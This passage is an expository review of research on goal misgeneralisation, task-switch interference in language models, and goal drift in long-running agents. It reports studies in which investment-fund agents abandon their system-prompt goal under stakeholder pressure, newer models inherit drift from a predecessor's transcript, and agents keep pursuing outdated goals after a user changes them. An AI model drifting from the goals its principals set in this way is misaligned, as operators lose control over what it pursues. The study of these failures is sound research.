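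Their explanation is a bound on the agent's average loss. Suppose the best possible score in a level is 1 and the worst is 0. An agent that always goes to the corner does perfectly well in ordinary levels and loses at most 1 point in each exceptional one. If exceptions make up a share α of the levels, its average loss is at most α. Training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the best average, and α is no greater than ε, the agent may still be pursuing the wrong goal. With 1 per cent exceptions, a policy that has learned nothing about cheese can be within 0.01 of the best average.

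Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training on levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, a level with the cheese far from the corner has a regret close to 1, so a program that searches for high regret will keep choosing such levels. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum will also score within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

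The strongest version of the method prevented the failure at every nonzero share of exceptional levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000, but it was given the exact best score for every level. One version that instead estimated the best score from the agent's own past results did worse than ordinary training in a game about keys and chests. The agent rarely got high scores by chance in that game's exceptional levels, so the estimates were misleading.

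The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the exceptional levels, which makes it useless for the vase problem. A robot that breaks a vase on the short route has a regret of 0 under the old reward, so the search for high regret would never single out rooms with vases.

Exceptions help an agent separate two cues, but predicting which cue an agent will follow without them would also be useful. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve had a single goal, and the rest learned a second goal after the first. Each agent then chose between objects in 276 pairings it had never practised, 100 times per pairing. A single score for each object, calculated separately for each agent, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often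 in 89.7 per cent of the pairings not used to calculate the scores.

Shape generally guided these choices more than colour did. Yet in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Brown and Young also found large differences among shapes and among colours, with crosses the most influential feature and black the least.

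After the second stage of training, their two-stage agents still placed some value on features they had learned to value in the first, even if the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared one feature, the agents learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would. Retraining on a corrected reward may therefore teach a system less than expected when an old cue still predicts most of the reward, although this evidence comes from tiny networks in artificial mazes.

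### Does the information really disappear?

The lack of a reward for representing the vase does not give the learner a reason to erase it. If a feature has no effect on reward, training has no consistent tendency to strengthen or weaken it, except as a by-product of learning about other things. Because a vase shares edges and colours with furniture that the robot has to avoid, some information about it could easily survive, and researchers can test for it with a linear probe.

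*ALER* (2026) sent agents through a chain of 20 corridors, each with its own cue, and used probes to identify the cues from the agents' internal state at the junctions. In corridors of length 50, the probes identified the previous corridor's cue with 99 per cent accuracy, even among cases with the same current cue. If only the current cue determines the correct turn, as the layout suggests, the agents were carrying information they no longer needed. But the previous cue had mattered one corridor earlier, so this is evidence that networks can be slow to discard a feature, not that they represent features that have never affected their reward.

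By contrast, in *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025), rewarding a network for making certain features easy for a linear probe to read also made features outside the training loss easier to read than in an untrained network. This did not happen when the network was trained without that extra reward. The network was a world model, which predicts how its environment will develop, and it was trained on a game. An untrained network is the right comparison because even random layers pass on some of what is in the image.

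Results from other world models are more encouraging but harder to interpret. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) used linear probes to recover the ball's position in Pong from two models, IRIS and DIAMOND, with R² values of 0.97 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The ball's position affects the score, however, so the result doesn't show what happens to a feature that never does.

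Probes can also mislead. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned, while a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. The second problem arose in one layer of the world models, where a linear probe for the ball's position had an R² of −0.27 and a small neural network reached 0.91. Even a successful probe is limited evidence, because a probe for vases might be detecting the table they usually stand beside. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on vision-language-action models, distinguishes several strengths of the claim that a network represents something. The weakest is that a probe can extract a correlated signal from situations like those in training, and the strongest is that editing the signal changes what the model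 does.

A more direct test uses the numbers from the vase example. The builder freezes the robot's perception, retrains only the part that chooses the route on the corrected reward, and measures the average return with vases in half the episodes. A result near 6 means the old features still distinguish the vase in a form the robot can use. If the result settles at 5, the retrained part cannot extract that information, and the builder should try a larger one before concluding that the information is gone. If the result stays at 4, the robot has not yet learned the new goal. Retraining the whole network shows whether 6 was attainable. To find out whether the old reward caused the loss, the builder can run the same test on a network with untrained perception.

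### Perception that does not depend on the reward

One remedy is to train perception without reward. The builder first trains an encoder to reconstruct or predict images, then freezes it and uses reward only to train the choice of action. This pushes the encoder to represent vases, because otherwise it can't fully predict images that contain them. The robot will still break vases while its reward permits it, but once the builder corrects the reward, the robot can recover both points instead of one.

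An encoder trained without a reward can still lose small objects. A vase may occupy only a few dozen pixels, so getting them wrong adds little to the total error. DINOv2, the image encoder behind SteerViT, was trained without any reward, yet it did poorly at matching pictures by an object added to them. The 2025 result on world models is a similar warning. Reward-free training also uses capacity on details that may never matter, a waste that Grimm and colleagues wanted to avoid. The builder can measure both problems by checking how well the encoder distinguishes objects that a future reward might depend on.

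Researchers can also return to the images after training. Armstrong and colleagues did this in CoinRun with a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI. It compared the original training images with unlabelled images from 50 new levels and produced two guesses about what the reward had been for: reaching the right-hand end or getting the coin. A person then chose between them. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for the standard agent. When nobody chose and the agent pursued the average of the two guesses, it got the coin in 65.4 per cent. This shows that the original images still contained information the standard agent had failed to use. However, the developers tested their own method on only one game, and it needed a person who could recognise the right answer.

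### Rewards made of reusable parts

Successor features, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent respond to a new reward without relearning everything. The builder describes each step by a list of features φ and assumes that every reward of interest is a weighted sum of them, with weights w. The agent learns the successor features ψ, which are the totals of each feature that it can expect if it takes a given action and then follows a given policy. The value of the action is then:

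Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

Future features normally count for less because of discounting, but the vase example can do without it. Suppose the features are crossings completed, steps taken and vases broken, and that the robot has learned the totals for both routes:

| Route | Crossings, steps, vases broken | Old weights (10, −1, 0) | New weights (10, −1, −6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no vase | (1, 3, 0) | 7 | 7 |
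| Short, with vase | (1, 3, 1) | 7 | 1 |
| Detour | (1, 5, 0) | 5 | 5 |

When the owner changes the last weight from 0 to −6, the robot can switch to the detour whenever there is a vase, without retraining. The method also keeps the robot perceiving vases while the weight on breaking them is 0, because it has to perceive them to predict how many it will break.

This works only if the list includes "vases broken". With only crossings and steps, the short route's totals are (1, 3) whether or not there is a vase, so no weights can make the robot treat the two cases differently. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the aim as learning features that serve a set of tasks with different rewards, so a reward outside that set may have no suitable weights. The weighted sum must also adequately describe the reward. If breaking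 a second vase is much worse than breaking the first, the builder needs another feature to express that. The totals are also specific to a policy, so a robot that has learned only about the short route may have no good estimate of the detour's totals.

The builder must therefore again predict which features might matter, though listing features is easier than listing correct penalties. Earlier tasks can supply part of the list. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that solves several sample tasks and keeps every variable that matters in at least one. They caution that the selected variables may not be enough if the samples are few or the new task is unusual. For example, if none of the sample tasks penalised broken vases, the algorithm would leave out whether a vase is broken.

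## Changing the goal partway through

A robot with successor features can change its goal as soon as its owner changes a weight. People and language models carry more over from the old goal. Just after people switch tasks, they respond more slowly and make more mistakes than when they repeat a task, even if they knew the switch was coming. Psychologists call this a switching cost. In a language model, the text of the earlier task normally stays in the context, where it competes with the new instruction for attention.

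### Old rewards and new searches

Selection history can pull a person's attention away from what they are trying to find. In *The Attention Habit II*, Anderson, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that it also affects what people try to find. Much of their evidence comes from a search task with two targets, say one red and one blue, among many other red and blue items. Finding either target is enough, so the sensible strategy is to search whichever colour has fewer items. People who had earlier earned rewards with one colour tended to search that colour even when the other would have been quicker. People who had received electric shocks paired with one colour tended to avoid it, although they knew the shocks were over, except for highly anxious people, who tended to search it.

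The avoidance is the more informative result because capture can't explain it. Rewards and shocks both make a colour more likely to capture attention involuntarily, yet people searched the shocked colour less. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the colours' history had biased people's choice of strategy. Such choices may not be deliberate, though. In another experiment they review, shocks made people less likely to move their eyes in a particular way, and people didn't notice the connection.

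### Worse than what?

Task-switch interference is worse performance on a new task because material from an earlier task is still in the context. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, measure it as a relative change:

interference = 100 × (score after another task − score after the same task) / score after the same task

If a model's accuracy is 80 per cent after examples of the same task and 68 per cent after examples of a different one, the interference is 100 × (68 − 80)/80 = −15, a relative loss of 15 per cent.

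The result depends heavily on the baseline. Earlier examples of the same task usually help, so part of the 15 per cent may come from losing that help. If the same model scores 64 per cent with no history, the other task has improved its performance by about 6 per cent.

This happened in the first study of the problem, *LLM Task Interference* by Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), which used no history as its baseline. The researchers gave four models a conversation of six exchanges on one task, with correct answers filled in, and then a question from another. The table shows how accuracy on abstract algebra questions changed relative to no history:

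| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (7B) | Mistral (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | +16.2% | +0.3% | −1.4% | +32.9% |
| Summarising | −10.4% | −7.6% | −19.3% | −22.6% |
| Judging film reviews | +1.8% | −9.2% | −13.1% | +12.2% |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1% | −7.6% | −12.3% | −8.5% |

Mistral scored 12.2 per cent higher on algebra after judging film reviews than it did with no history, but about 16 per cent lower than it did after other algebra questions (1.122/1.329 is about 0.84). A developer can use the first comparison to decide whether to clear the conversation, and the second to see how much a relevant conversation would have helped.

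Some of the margins of error are as large as the effects, and the losses did not occur with every new task. When the new task was judging film reviews, nearly all the changes were below 3 per cent. The difference between the two tasks did not predict the losses well, and Gupta and colleagues concluded that the losses also depend on the model.

They also proposed a measure that needs no correct answers. It takes the answer the model would give without any history and compares its probability without and with the history:

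sensitivity = average of log(probability without history / probability with history)

If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the sensitivity is log 3, or about 1.1. Sensitivity measures how much the history disturbs the model, which may not be harmful. Llama 2 had the highest sensitivity in the study, 31.5, after other algebra questions, but its accuracy hardly changed.

A third baseline, neutral text of the same length, separates the effect of the old task from the effect of a longer context. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025) included this baseline. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85 per cent of questions correctly with only relevant material, 82 per cent with neutral filler, and 78 per cent when unrelated material came first. That last decline was not statistically significant, and three of the other four models scored zero in every condition, so the study is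 more useful for its design than for its results.

### Which switches hurt most

Kawarada and colleagues tested four models on every pairing of six tasks, three using only text and three using images. The history contained one, three or five correctly answered examples. They compared task switches that changed the type of input, the need for reasoning or the form of the answer with task switches that didn't.

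Changing the type of input did the most damage. With five examples, it added 3.6 to 11.7 percentage points to the loss, depending on the model. Changing the form of the answer added 6.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini but had no significant effect on the others. Changing the need for reasoning did no significant harm to any model. The direction of the switch also mattered greatly:

| Model | Text to image, one example | Text to image, five examples | Image to text, one example | Image to text, five examples |
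|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.7% | −35.5% | +0.9% | −4.5% |
| Gemma-3n | −18.9% | −42.7% | −2.1% | −7.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | −19.8% | −29.0% | +0.9% | −0.8% |
| Pixtral | −12.9% | −19.0% | +0.6% | −3.2% |

Kawarada and colleagues' examples suggest that at least part of the loss on image tasks comes from how the models word their answers. After mathematics questions, GPT-4.1-mini's answers about pictures grew from an average of 1.69 words to 3.69. One answer changed from "yes" to "Yes, the leaves are large", which did not match the expected answer. The scores for all three image tasks depend on wording, whereas two of the three text tasks have a fixed set of answers. The same-task baseline also widens the gap, because it includes five examples of the short answers that score well. This explanation is simpler than the one Kawarada and colleagues suggest, which is that a long text history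 overwhelms the models' processing of images.

A developer can test which of the two explanations is right by adding "answer in one word" to the new request, or by having someone judge whether the longer answers are correct. If the loss disappears, the old task had changed how the model wrote its answers, and the model had processed the picture well enough to answer correctly.

### Examples that stick

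The new request in these tests described the new task, but in *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) gave models only examples. They trained small transformers on sequences of numerical examples, each pairing an input with the output of a hidden function. The function was linear in some sequences and quadratic (a weighted sum of the squared inputs) in others. In the tests, the examples switched from one kind of function to the other partway through, and the model had to predict the next output of the new function.

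More examples of the old function increased the error, and more examples of the new one reduced it, with diminishing returns. Rød and colleagues call this persistent influence of the old examples "context stickiness". A learner that averaged all its evidence would behave similarly. Suppose the old examples point to 0 and the new ones to 1. After 10 old and 5 new examples, the average is 0.33. Ten more new examples raise it to 0.60, and another ten raise it only to 0.71. A learner that recognised the switch could discard the old examples and reach 1 almost at once.

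Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest when the examples switched to quadratic, but they were much worse at switching back, apparently because they had partly forgotten linear functions. Models trained on both kinds in random order recovered least. No training sequence contained a switch, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on switches would fix the problem. Rød and colleagues caution that the sizes of these effects do not carry over to large language models.

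### When nobody announces the change

Sometimes the only sign of a new goal is that the old behaviour stops working. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to study this, people match cards by colour, shape or number and learn only whether each match was right. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) uses a version in which the rule changes without notice after eight correct matches in a row. The best strategy is to keep a rule after a success and try another after a failure.

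Results for AI models conflict. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that language models were much less accurate than people and kept applying the old rule just as often, no matter how long the new one had been in force. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) makes the opposite claim for vision-language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) separately counts returns to a rule that feedback has already ruled out and errors on a rule after three correct responses in a row. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish between these opposite faults.

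In card sorting, one failure is enough to reject a rule. Most feedback is less reliable, and a system that dropped its goal after every failure would never settle on one. Zou, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Neuromodulated Goal-Driven Perception in Uncertain Domains*, built an early model of how to tell an unlucky trial from a changed goal. They based it on a theory about two neuromodulators, chemicals that regulate activity across large parts of the brain. The theory holds that acetylcholine tracks expected uncertainty, the unreliability a person already knows about, while noradrenaline tracks unexpected uncertainty, the surprise of finding that the situation itself has changed.

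The model receives an image of two handwritten digits side by side and has to name the one that fits a hidden goal: even, odd, low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). It keeps a strength for each goal, initially 1, and a single surprise level, initially 0.25. On each trial it picks a goal at random, favouring the stronger ones. It then works backwards from the chosen goal through a trained network to find the pixels that support that goal, suppresses the other pixels, and runs the altered image through the network to name the digit.

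If the goal and the digit are both right, the model multiplies that goal's strength by 1.04 and the surprise level by 0.97. Otherwise it multiplies them by 0.99 and 1.02. The surprise level can't fall below 0.25. The model returns everything to its initial values when:

surprise > m / (0.5 + m)

where m is the average strength of the four goals. At the initial strengths, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

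These numbers separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Because a success lowers surprise by 3 per cent and a failure raises it by 2 per cent, surprise builds up only if the model fails on more than about 61 per cent of trials. If the model follows a goal that applies 70 per cent of the time, it fails too rarely for surprise to build up. The reset is necessary because the strengths adapt badly on their own. Even a goal that succeeds on only 30 per cent of trials gets stronger on average, because each success adds 4 per cent and each failure removes only 1.

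In the tests, the main goal changed about every 400 trials, and its opposite applied on the remaining trials. Zou and colleagues describe the recovery as rapid but give no average time. The update rules allow an estimate for a switch to the opposite goal. It assumes that the model keeps guessing the old goal, recognises every digit and has a fixed threshold of 0.67:

| How often the main goal applies | Failures if the model keeps the old goal | Estimated trials until the reset | Wrong guesses of the goal, whole test | Wrong guesses if it always chose the main goal |
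|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 51 | 26.0% | 1% |
| 85% | 85% | 80 | 38.9% | 15% |
| 70% | 70% | 208 | 53.3% | 30% |

The less reliable the goal, the longer the model takes to detect that it has changed. The last two columns differ by 23 to 25 percentage points in every row, so the model lost about a quarter of all trials to exploring and recovering. Larger updates would speed up the reset but also cause more false alarms.

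Zou and colleagues' model also gets unusually helpful feedback, because it learns when it has guessed the wrong goal even if its answer fits the right one. The digit 4 is both even and low, so a user who wanted an even digit would accept it from a system that was looking for low ones, and the system would not discover its mistake. The model chooses among four goals that its designers listed, but a user's new goal may not be on any list.

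### Agents whose users change their minds

There appears to be no direct successor to this model for present-day agents, but researchers have begun to test how agents cope when a goal changes. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) counts the turns until an agent acknowledges a new goal, calls a relevant tool and achieves the goal. In one set of airline tasks, Gemini recovered from only 48.6 per cent of changes, even when the user stated the change. In one conversation, a user asked to do something else first, but the agent kept listing transactions.

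*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with simulated users who may change what they want without fully saying so, sometimes prompted by the agent's own question. These users also start with a flawed request and have limited patience. After a change, an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that asked no questions succeeded in 45.9 per cent of online shopping tasks, 33.3 per cent of retail service tasks and 28.7 per cent of airline tasks. An agent that could ask simple questions reached 48.8, 56.1 and 40.8 per cent, although the airline figures vary by about 7 points between runs. Questions also help to repair the flawed first request, so not all of the gain comes from noticing the change.

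Speed can be a misleading measure of how well an agent recovers from a goal change. Among successful shopping attempts, the agent that asked no questions reacted about twice as fast as the agent that asked them, but it succeeded less often. The method that least often failed by pursuing an outdated goal also had the lowest overall success rate. Builders therefore need the success rate after a change alongside any measure of speed or of how often an agent pursues an outdated goal.

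### What to keep at the switch

Once a developer knows that the goal has changed, there are four obvious ways to continue:

| Choice | What the model still has | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the goal | Everything | Nothing, but the old task still competes for attention |
| Summarise | What the summary's writer thought important | Details that seemed irrelevant |
| Clear the context | The new request | Earlier facts, limits and unfinished requests |
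| Start a fresh agent | The new request and a handover note | The old agent's context, and any working state that the note omits |

Restating the goal takes the least effort and is least likely to lose information, but it may not be enough. In the experiments by Gupta and by Kawarada, the new request already stated the task in full, yet the old one still interfered. Neither study tested whether repeating or emphasising the request would help.

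The evidence on summaries is mixed. Rød and colleagues describe an experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which a model answered questions about short stories. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent with one story in the context to about 75 per cent with eight. Summarising the earlier stories did not prevent the decline, but deleting the oldest ones stabilised accuracy.

A correct summary can work far better than the full conversation. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three models track things such as budgets and stock over 100 turns. They answered 8 to 11 per cent of questions correctly after turn 20 when given the full conversation, and 65 to 71 per cent when given an exact summary of the current state instead. But a program wrote that summary from the true state, and Şenol expects the models' own summaries to do worse. The task also stayed the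 same, so the test did not cover the main danger of a goal switch, which is that someone writes the summary with the old goal in mind. It is safer to write the summary after the switch, with the new goal known and the full record still available.

Gupta and colleagues used an empty history as their baseline, so their table gives a direct estimate of the effect of clearing the context. Clearing the summarising task would have recovered Mistral's 22.6 per cent loss in algebra, but clearing the film reviews would have removed a gain of 12.2 per cent. Those algebra questions did not depend on anything earlier, whereas a user who asks an agent to do something else first expects it to return to the original request, which a cleared context no longer contains.

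A developer can also clear only the model's own replies. Şenol tried this on 48 mathematics problems that the user revealed piece by piece. Final accuracy rose from 68.8 to 89.6 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 6.3 to 35.4 per cent for Mistral-7B, which otherwise tended to keep asking for more information after it had all the pieces. Llama-4 Scout's smaller gain was not significant. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), neutralising a model's earlier replies helped in some conversations and hurt in others, even when the length stayed the same. A reply may contain a result that the next step needs, so a developer should carry over any such result before deleting the reply.

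None of these studies compares a fresh agent with one whose context has been cleared. If both use the same model and receive the same text, there is little reason to expect different answers. The practical differences come from outside the context. A fresh agent may have no record that the previous agent reserved a flight but didn't pay for it, so the handover note should list unfinished actions as well as facts. If the two agents share a memory store, retrieval can also bring back preferences from the old task.

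## Keeping a goal in force over a long run

Some goals should stay in force through every change of task. For example, a coding agent that may edit only certain files has to respect that limit even after hundreds of steps, when the instruction is far back in its context. Gradually departing from such a goal is called goal drift. The model can still attend to the instruction, so something other than lost access must explain why the instruction loses its effect.

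### How a goal's share of attention shrinks

One explanation is dilution. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so each new token takes a little weight from the tokens before it. Suppose a goal takes up P tokens, t other tokens follow it, and a head gives every token the same score. The goal's share of the attention is then:

share = P/(P + t)

A trained head may favour the goal. If the goal's tokens score higher than the rest by b, the share is the same as for an instruction with boosted attention:

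share = Peᵇ/(Peᵇ + t)

For a goal of 200 tokens, the two formulas give these shares:

| Tokens after the goal | Share with equal scores | Share with an advantage of 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

An advantage of 4.6 multiplies the goal's weight by about 100, so the text can grow 100 times as long before the share falls to a given level. A fixed advantage only delays the decline, because to hold the share at half, the advantage b has to equal ln(t/P), which rises as the text grows. Xiang proves that in most current designs the scores cannot exceed a fixed limit, so a goal of fixed length must eventually lose its share. The table is only a rough guide to a real model, because heads differ in what they favour and a goal may be effective with far less than half of the attention.

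Dilution was an early explanation for drift in chatbots. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that within a few rounds of dialogue, chatbots increasingly strayed from their system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. As Xiang recounts, they attributed this to decaying attention and proposed a correction called split-softmax.

### What remains of a prompt

Xiang's preprint of October 2026 measures how much of a prompt remains in a model's internal activity. Xiang followed two different prompts with the same human-written passage, so any remaining difference in activity must come from the prompts. For example, one prompt might say that it was raining in Paris and the other that it was snowing. If the model had continued freely from each prompt, the texts would soon have differed, and that alone would have made the activity differ.

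The difference shrank roughly as a power of the number of tokens since the prompt:

difference ∝ 1/t^α

With an α of 1, the rate of pure dilution, a passage ten times as long leaves 10 per cent of the difference. Beyond the first layers, trained models had an α of about 0.55 to 0.7, which leaves 20 to 28 per cent, compared with about 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained models with random weights, which leaves 32 to 63 per cent. Training therefore made the prompt's influence fade faster. The difference faded at the same rate whether the two sentences were unrelated or differed in one word.

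The difference can shrink more slowly than expected from dilution alone, because tokens soon after the prompt take in some of its content and later tokens can get it from them. In an untrained model with 160 million parameters, this relay accounted for 73 to 97 per cent of the difference that remained late in the passage, in every layer after the first. Training weakened the relay within about the first billion tokens.

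A developer cannot use these exponents to estimate how fast an agent forgets its goal. The prompts were ordinary sentences followed by unrelated Wikipedia passages. Keeping track of rain in Paris does not help a model predict an article on something else, so some of the fading may be useful selective attention. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and those used for the exponents had not been trained to follow instructions. A single independent researcher made the measurements.

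Xiang also proves that the difference must eventually fall almost as fast as 1/t. But for a trained model and a 28-token prompt, this limit would constrain the difference only after hundreds of millions of tokens, and the longest measurements stopped at 2,048.

When the models wrote their own continuations, the effect of the prompt's language lasted. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier that saw only the recent text could still identify which of two languages the prompt had used with 81 to 84 per cent accuracy (chance is 50). It could no longer detect a changed word, a paraphrase or a change of genre. Xiang's explanation is that the prompt sets the language of the first few words, and each later word follows the language of the text so far. A model's own output can therefore sustain a goal after the prompt's direct effect has faded, and it could sustain a departure from the goal in the same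 way.

### An investment agent under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied drift in agents' actions. They had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in, and the agent traded shares each quarter. The companies were split into two groups so that the same purchases could not both cut emissions and maximise profit. The agent also received news articles and stakeholder emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, but none ordered it to switch. Telling the agent by email that higher profits would help pension funds had more effect than a blunt demand.

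The drift score is the drop, under pressure, in the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share is 80 per cent in a run without pressure and 60 per cent in a run with it, the score is 0.2. After 30 quarters of pressure, agents whose prompt simply stated the goal scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the other goal nearly eliminated the drift.

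A harder version kept the explicit wording but told the agent to pursue profit temporarily in order to cut emissions later. Once the fund reached a certain size, the agent had to return to its main goal and sell the high-emission shares. Agents drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, some of which included more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking. Failing to sell the old shares was more common than buying the wrong new ones.

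Arike and colleagues then tested two possible causes of drift, distance and imitation. To test distance, they replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and drift was much lower in nearly every case. To test imitation, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of random replies.

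They concluded that agents drift mainly by imitating the pattern of earlier replies, but called the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The first test could also understate dilution, because a model may find a repeated token easier to ignore than thousands of words of meaningful text. In the second test, an agent that copied the nonsense could not trade, so it got the worst possible score even though it had not adopted another goal.

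### Drift passed on in a transcript

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation to test newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When given an explicit goal of maximising profit, these models hardly drifted in 30 quarters of pressure, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then had each newer model manage the fund for ten more quarters after giving it the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted.

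Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini adopted the drift. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In another test, with 32 quarters under a temporary goal in the transcript, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters.

In a related experiment, each model produced its own transcript by pursuing profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote its system prompt to call for lower emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude kept pursuing profit. Distance from the prompt can't fully explain this, because Qwen3 had kept to its goal for 30 quarters when its past actions were consistent with that goal. However, one of the two goals may also have been easier for Qwen3 to follow.

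Some of the inherited drift may reflect a failure to sell old shares rather than a change of goal. The new model took over GPT-4o mini's shares as well as its transcript. After the 32-quarter phase, most models put new money into the right companies but did not sell the old shares, and the score counted this as drift. When the prompt explicitly said that the agent should also reinvest the money in existing shares, GPT-5-mini stopped drifting, but most other models changed little. The pressure test also relied on a single run by GPT-4o mini, so another transcript might give different results.

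The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency department, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while under pressure to treat the most seriously ill first. Nearly all the newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, with Qwen3 the main exception. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less likely to cause confusion than managing a fund. Resisting drift is only desirable when the goal is good, and many people would want a hospital agent to abandon this one.

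A simpler test of obedience cannot replace these long runs. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3 came next, even though it readily inherited drift in the long runs. Gemini and the standard version of Claude usually followed the user.

### Drift that levels off

Drift may also stop growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose that a conversation pushes a model away from its goal while other influences pull it back, until the two balance. If D is the amount of drift, a simple version of their model is:

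change in D at the next turn = a + bD

When b is negative, drift stops changing on average at −a/b. If a is 2 and b is −0.5, drift that starts at 0 rises to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4. If a reminder then lowered drift from 4 to 2, drift would climb back to 3 and then 3.5. In this model, a single reminder lowers drift only temporarily, and keeping it lower requires regular reminders.

Dongre and colleagues measured drift as the difference between a model's next-word predictions and GPT-4.1's, given the same conversation and the original goal. In one task, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as exactly three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly chatty style. In the other, models played shop or airline customers. Drift varied around a stable level in both tasks, and the estimates of b were all negative.

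The evidence for a stable level is stronger than the evidence for a pull towards it. Values that vary at random around a fixed average also give a negative b, because a lower value tends to follow an unusually high one. If each turn's drift were independent of the last, b would be about −1, and four of the six estimates lie between −0.96 and −1.25. For one model with reminders, b was −2.4, a value at which the equation predicts growing swings instead of a stable level. The writing task also lasted only eight turns, so it provides little evidence about an agent that works for hours.

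### Which explanation is right?

The proposed explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Any long text after the goal weakens it, whatever the text says | Long neutral text does no harm |
| Imitation | Past actions that conflict with the goal weaken it, and actions that agree with it do not | A conflicting transcript does no more harm than neutral text of the same length |
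| Ambiguous goal | Drift depends on the wording and can begin early | Exact wording makes no difference |
| Levelling off | Drift rises and then stays at one level while conditions stay the same | Drift keeps rising in much longer runs |

More than one of these accounts can be true. Levelling off describes how drift changes over time but doesn't explain what causes it. A vague goal could also make the agent more likely to imitate its past actions, because it has to look to them to work out what the goal means.

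One experiment could separate most of them. It would vary the length of the transcript (say 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 tokens), its content (neutral, in line with the goal or against it) and the wording of the goal (vague or exact), giving 18 combinations. Every agent would then face the same decision with the same portfolio, so that none started from a worse position. The neutral text should be varied prose, because a repeated token may be too easy to ignore.

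Repeating the goal just before the decision would be a further test, because it makes the goal prominent again without changing what the agent has already done. If agents whose transcripts conflict with the goal still drift, dilution is not the main cause. Boosting attention to the goal would be less informative, because it could also reduce the influence of bad examples.

Until someone runs such an experiment, imitation is the best-supported cause of drift in the investment agents. Dilution probably matters too, at least in small models, where extra attention to an instruction clearly improves how well they follow it.

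### Repeating the goal or boosting attention to it

Repeating the goal counters dilution. If a 200-token goal reappears after every 1,800 tokens of other text, an attention head that scores all tokens equally gives the goal about 10 per cent of its attention, however long the run lasts. The copies also take up a tenth of the context.

The direct evidence comes from short conversations. When Dongre and colleagues reminded the simulated customers of their goal at the fourth and seventh turns, average drift fell by 6 to 12 per cent in three open models. A separate model rated the replies 3.3–3.4 out of 5 with reminders, compared with 2.7–2.9 without them. The estimated stable level of drift for one model, Llama 3.1 70B, rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

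Reminders leave past mistakes in the transcript, so they may do little to stop the agent from imitating those mistakes. The developer should copy the goal into each reminder from the original instruction, because an agent that writes its own reminders may restate a goal that has already drifted.

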